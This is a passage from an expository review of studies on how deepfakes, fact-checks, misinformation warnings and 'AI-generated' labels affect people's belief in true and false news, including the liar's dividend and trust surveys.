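The readers in the example also go from too credulous to too sceptical. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, measure this with a "skepticism bias", the error on true items minus the error on false ones. Before the warning, the readers misjudge 20% of true items and 40% of false ones, a bias of −20 points. Afterwards, they misjudge 35% and 25%, a bias of +10 points.

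Pfänder and Altay combined 67 papers in which 194,438 people from 40 countries judged the accuracy of news. People rated true news as more accurate than false news, by 1.12 standard deviations. They were also better at recognising false news as false than true news as true, by 0.32 standard deviations. People were more sceptical of news that didn't suit their politics, but they told true from false about equally well whether or not it did. Pfänder and Altay conclude that there is more room to increase belief in true news than to reduce belief in false news.

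That conclusion applies to false news that fact-checkers have already rejected, which may be easier to recognise than false news they haven't checked. People may also be more suspicious of a headline when a researcher asks them to judge it than when they come across it in daily life.

### Doubting real videos after seeing fake ones

Well before today's video generators, Vaccari and Chadwick (2020) tested the effects of political deepfakes on a large representative sample of the UK population. Their paper, *Deepfakes and disinformation*, found that the deepfakes were more likely to leave people uncertain than to mislead them. This uncertainty was associated with lower trust in news on social media.

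The second finding is less secure than the first because researchers can randomly assign who watches a deepfake but not who feels uncertain about it. People who already distrust the news may be quicker to feel uncertain. Trusting social media a little less could also be a sensible reaction to learning that such videos exist.

*Seeing Is Not Believing* (Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI videos affect how people perceive genuine ones. The 100 participants first watched either AI-generated videos or videos made by people, and then all of them watched videos made by people. Those who had started with AI videos doubted the later videos more and were less confident in their own judgement, even though the researchers had clearly told them which videos were AI-made.

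Viewers in this experiment didn't have to be deceived to become more doubtful. But the experiment was small. Its second set of videos also contained no fakes, so it can't show whether the doubtful viewers' ability to tell real videos from fake ones improved, worsened or stayed the same.

People can also reject a fake for reasons that would make them reject a genuine recording. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examines comments on an AI-made recording in which General al-Burhan of Sudan appeared to discuss military operations with a deputy. The person who posted it accused him of orchestrating an attack on civilians. Commenters generally distrusted the post, mostly because it conflicted with their political views. Only 10.3% of the comments were about the use of AI. A test with this recording alone would make the commenters seem able to tell real recordings from fake ones. Researchers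 would need to show them an equally unwelcome real recording to find out whether they can.

### Side effects of warnings and fact-checks

In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) tested common responses to false content on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Each participant saw two posts on a mock Facebook page. Depending on the group, the posts contained fact-checks, tips for judging news or news coverage of false content, and a control group saw none of these. Everyone then rated the accuracy of three true and two invented statements from 1 to 4.

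The table gives the American results, in points on that scale.

| What participants saw | Fall in ratings of false statements | Fall in ratings of true statements |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-checks that emphasised who made the claim | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Fact-checks that emphasised the claim itself | 0.37 | Not significant |
| Tips for spotting fake news | 0.14 | Not significant |
| Tips for spotting bias | Not significant | 0.10 |
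| Coverage of false content | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Coverage that added that false content isn't widespread | 0.27 | 0.13 |

Only the two kinds of fact-check improved discernment. In Poland, none of the six interventions improved it, and ordinary coverage of false content made it worse. In Hong Kong, no intervention had a significant effect, perhaps because the participants were younger.

The difference between the two kinds of fact-check was not itself significant, and in Poland the kind that reduced belief in true statements was the one that emphasised the claim. The second row therefore doesn't show that fact-checks are harmless if they leave out the speaker.

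Better discernment may not make people's ratings more accurate overall. The first kind of fact-check lowered ratings of false statements about three times as much as ratings of true ones. Calculated as in the worked example, it would make ratings less accurate on average if more than about three-quarters of what people read was true. Hoes and colleagues likewise argue that any increase in scepticism falls mostly on accurate news, because most people see much more of it than inaccurate news.

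There are two reasons to be less pessimistic. When the researchers questioned the Americans again a week later, all the effects, good and bad, had disappeared. Fact-checks also address particular claims, and correcting a dangerous one could justify some temporary doubt about other things. The interventions mostly left trust in journalists, scientists and other institutions unchanged, so a survey measuring only that trust would have missed the side effect.

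A mistaken warning can make people doubt accurate information. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) tested fact-checks written by a popular AI model of the time. The model correctly identified 90% of the false headlines, but its fact-checks did not significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones. Fact-checks by humans did. People became less likely to believe true headlines that the model had wrongly labeled false, and more likely to believe false headlines that it had labeled as uncertain. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but readers who trust them more may also be more affected by each mistake.

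Lessons about a particular subject can have side effects too. In *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism*, a health-focused lesson made American adults more suspicious of accurate cancer news. The paper recommends teaching people what to trust as well as what to doubt. People who were most misinformed about cancer gained the most from the brief lessons, which is a reason to aim the lessons at them instead of at everyone.

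### "AI-generated" labels on true headlines

Labels that identify AI-made content can have a similar effect. In two experiments with 4,034 Americans, Pennycook and colleagues (2022) found that people rated headlines as less accurate if they were written by AI. This made people more likely to reject false headlines, but also true ones.

In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) tested the effect of labeling headlines "AI-generated" on 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. The label made participants rate headlines as less accurate and made them less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or AI had written them. According to The Decoder's *People distrust headlines labeled as AI-generated*, participants seem to have assumed that AI had done all the work. They didn't take the label to mean that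 a headline was false.

A second experiment supports this explanation. The label did not reduce belief among participants who were told that "AI-generated" meant only that AI had improved an article's clarity and style. It did reduce belief among those who were told that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article, and among those given no definition. A label that explained what the AI did might therefore reduce belief in accurate reporting less. The EU avoids part of the problem by exempting AI-written text under human editorial control from labelling.

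Such labels don't make AI-written policy arguments less persuasive, but when a headline reports that a minister has resigned, readers have little besides its source to help them judge whether it's true.

### The liar's dividend

The *liar's dividend* is the advantage a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron introduced the term, arguing that once people know about convincing deepfakes, anyone caught on camera can claim the footage is fake.

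Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar’s Dividend*, ran five experiments with 15,287 American adults. Participants learned about a real incident in which one of four former politicians had said something insensitive or embarrassing. Some then read a response, invented by the researchers, in which the politician dismissed the story as fake. One version emphasised how hard it is to know what is true these days, and another blamed political opponents to rally the politician's supporters.

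When participants had read about the scandal, both responses increased support for the politician by 0.15 to 0.24 standard deviations in the two main experiments. In the first of these, 44% of those who saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read one.

Video was harder to dismiss. In the first experiment, in February 2021, neither response helped a politician whose remarks participants had seen on video. In a November 2022 repeat, the appeal to uncertainty failed again, but blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. More people had heard of deepfakes by then, and the experiment took place just after an election, when partisan feeling may have been stronger. Schiff and colleagues can't tell which of these mattered, or whether the two groups of participants differed.

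The comparison between text and video is imperfect because the politicians' denials also differed. In the text condition they said that the story was false, while in the video condition they said that the video was a deepfake. The second claim may be harder to believe because somebody would have had to make the effort to fake a video.

The dividend also may not come entirely from people's fear of fakes. In another of the experiments, calling the story fake won more support than apologising, but the researchers say only that it was "at least as effective" as a simple denial. If a simple denial works about as well, some of the dividend comes from denying the story, whether or not the politician calls it fake. Calling the story fake also had mixed effects on whether people believed the scandal, so some participants may have supported the politician for other reasons, such as loyalty.

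A more recent experiment found a large liar's dividend for video. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, showed 182 people in a German sample a genuine video of one of two American politicians slurring their words, with the claim that the politician was drunk. Participants then read a statement in which the politician either called the video a deepfake or apologised. Those who read the deepfake claim rated the politician's leadership about 1.2 points higher on a 1 to 7 scale than those who read the apology.

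The difference may come more from the apology than from the deepfake claim. An apology for being drunk at work confirms that the politician was drunk, and the experiment had no group in which the politician stayed silent. Grohmann and colleagues estimate that only 0.2 of the 1.2 points came from people thinking the video was manipulated. When asked whether it was, participants who read the deepfake claim gave average answers of 4.1 for one politician and 5.2 for the other, where 4 meant "undecided". The participants were mostly students who knew nothing about either politician. American voters would have had other evidence, including whether they already liked the politician.

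The two studies' results therefore conflict less than their conclusions. Schiff and colleagues compared dismissing a video with saying nothing and found little benefit, while Grohmann and colleagues compared it with confessing and found a large one. But the German experiment took place in early 2024, when viewers had more reason to doubt a video than in 2021. They have even more reason now, so the older results are weak evidence that dismissing a video still brings little benefit.

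Neither study found that false claims of fakery reduced trust in the media generally. A politician can escape blame for a scandal without making people more suspicious of other news. Fact-checks may also help, since in another experiment by Schiff and colleagues they could eliminate what a politician gained by lying.

A liar in court may benefit without persuading anyone. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) considers a military commander who faces a video of himself giving an unlawful order and falsely says that someone cloned his voice. Even if the judges at the International Criminal Court eventually reject the claim, it could delay the case, require expensive experts and reduce the weight they give to the video. A survey of public trust would not detect these effects.

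The suspicion that can help a liar can also work against people who want genuine footage to be believed. During the 2026 Iran war, so many AI-made videos were circulating that some people mistook a real video from the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, for a fake. The *Liar's dividend* entry on Kris Yotam's wiki describes the case, citing The New York Times.

Such doubts can have serious consequences. In Gabon, a claim that a video showing the president in good health was a deepfake helped spur an attempted military coup, according to Schiff and colleagues.

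### When lower trust goes with more reading

In *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026) tested whether people read a newspaper less when they trust it less. In February and March 2025, 17,199 readers of the Süddeutsche Zeitung, a respected German daily, took one of two randomly assigned picture quizzes. One quiz asked them which pictures AI had made, and the other asked where real news pictures had been taken.

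Readers got 28% of the answers right on the AI quiz, close to the 25% they would have got by guessing among the four options per question. They became more concerned about false content than those who took the other quiz, by 0.31 standard deviations. Their trust in a group of news outlets and platforms, including the Süddeutsche Zeitung itself, fell by about 0.05 standard deviations. In 2025, Campante and colleagues gave this fall as 0.1, which is also small.

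Yet these readers visited the newspaper's website more. Among those whose browsing the researchers could track, daily visits rose by about 2.5% over the first three days, compared with readers who took the other quiz. After five months, the share of these readers who still subscribed was about 1.1 percentage points higher than in the other group, which amounts to roughly a third fewer cancellations.

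Campante and colleagues explain this with a model in which people choose a source by comparing it with the alternatives. Suppose a reader thinks the newspaper is right 95% of the time and social media 70% of the time. After the quiz, she lowers these figures to 93% and 60%. She trusts both less, but the newspaper's advantage has grown from 25 percentage points to 33, so she has more reason to read it.

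The trust ratings fit this explanation only roughly. On a scale from 0 to 3, trust in the Süddeutsche Zeitung fell by 0.019 points, compared with 0.049 for the tabloid Bild and 0.047 for Instagram. Trust in TikTok fell by only 0.020, but it was already so low that it could hardly fall further.

The result may not apply to less committed readers. About 94% of those who took the quiz were subscribers, and they gave the newspaper an average trust rating of 2.9 out of 3. Visits increased among heavy readers but not light readers, and the increase faded within a few weeks. Because the quiz came from the newspaper, it may also have reminded readers that the paper's journalists check pictures. In February 2026, a follow-up survey with a different sample of 1,683 people found no significant effect on concern or trust.

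This experiment didn't measure belief in true stories, so it can't show whether readers were better informed afterwards. It does show that a lower score on a trust question can accompany greater use of a good source. The survey answers showed a small loss for the newspaper but the subscription records showed a gain, so a researcher using only one measure would have missed this.

### Deceptive content or alarm about it?

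A successful deception doesn't immediately reduce trust. Someone who believes a fake video has no new reason to doubt videos until she learns that it was fake or hears that fakes are common. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues judged that 94 of the 112 suspected AI fakes they studied added to the public's reasons to distrust information, because those 94 gave a substantially false or misleading picture. They were judging the fakes, and the people who believed them may not have become less trusting.

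News coverage of false content, warnings about it and general alarm may therefore be what lowers trust, as several of the experiments above suggest. Hoes and colleagues reduced belief in true statements by showing people coverage of false content, and the German readers lost a little trust after a quiz that openly used AI pictures.

Other research examines the effects of believing that disinformation is widespread. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues cite Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2024), who studied alarmist talk about disinformation in the United States, as evidence that this belief affects people's satisfaction with democracy. The title of Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's paper describes the effects as "negative". Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues also cite 2020 work by Michael Hameleers, Toni van der Meer and Anna Brosius, who linked feeling "disinformed" to lower compliance with Covid guidelines.

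Such links can run in both directions. A person who distrusts the government may ignore its health advice and, for the same reason, feel that officials are lying. An experiment avoids this problem by changing people's perceptions at random. In *It's All Fake News* (2025), Rasul, Oh and colleagues reported an experiment with 637 participants. Perceiving false content in traditional news and on social media lowered people's intention to get news from either, or from AI. The effect did not depend significantly on their politics or on how much they trusted the media.

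Differences between the studies could explain why this result seems to contradict the German one. Rasul and colleagues asked people what they intended to do, while Campante and colleagues recorded what people did. The American participants were also thinking about whole categories of news, while the Germans had a particular newspaper they already valued. Someone could decide to read less news and cut everything except her favourite paper.

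To separate the effects of deception and alarm, researchers could randomly assign people to four groups. One would see an unlabelled deepfake, another would read a news report about deepfakes, a third would get both, and a fourth neither. All four would then judge a mix of true and false items. If belief in true items fell only in the groups that read the report, alarm would be the cause. If it fell most in the group that got both, the two effects would be combining. That seems likely outside the laboratory, since journalists report on deepfakes partly in response to new ones.

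Warnings are still needed even if alarm causes most of the loss of trust, because people who never hear about fake doctors are more likely to believe one. These studies suggest that warnings should be accurate about how common the problem is and specific about what to doubt. Vague reassurance isn't enough, since belief in true statements fell just as much when Hoes and colleagues added to their coverage that false content isn't widespread. They suggest that an actual figure might work better.

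### What trust surveys can show

The best-known international survey is the Reuters Institute's annual Digital News Report. In its 2025 edition, 40% of people across 48 countries and territories said they trusted most news most of the time. The figure was also 40% in 2023 and 2024, down from 44% in 2021, during the pandemic.

AI image and video generators improved greatly between 2023 and 2025, so the steady figure is some evidence against a sudden collapse of trust. Deepfakes could still have lowered trust while something else raised it by the same amount. A large fall wouldn't have shown that deepfakes were the cause, either.

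A loss of trust in accurate information may also have political causes. Schiff and colleagues list a dozen countries, including Brazil and Myanmar, where politicians have copied the American habit of dismissing reports as "fake news". Supporters who believe these politicians may lose trust in accurate newspapers without ever seeing a deepfake.

Changes in where people get their news can also lower average trust, even if nobody changes their mind about any source. Suppose people trust 60% of what they read in newspapers and 20% of what they see on social media. If a quarter of their news comes from social media, they trust 50% of their news overall. If that share rises to half, they trust only 40%.

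In a 2025 Statistics Canada survey, 47% of Canadians said telling true news from false had become harder over the previous three years, while 42% saw no change and 11% found it easier. In 2023, 44% had said it was getting harder. The two surveys used different sampling methods, and Statistics Canada warns against comparing their results too directly.

These answers also reflect how well people think they can tell true content from false, which may differ from how well they actually do it. About half of Canadians with a university degree said the task had become harder, compared with roughly two in five of those who hadn't finished high school. The graduates may be struggling more, or they may be more aware of how convincing false content has become.

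People with a great deal of confidence in the Canadian media were slightly less likely than everyone else to report increasing difficulty knowing what to believe (44% compared with 49%). This difficulty could reduce confidence in the media, or people who distrust the media could have more difficulty because there are fewer sources they are willing to check. Interviewing the same people every year would show whether confidence or difficulty usually changes first. Adding browsing records and short tests of true and false headlines would also show whether the people who lost trust had seen more fakes, and whether they had stopped believing accurate news.
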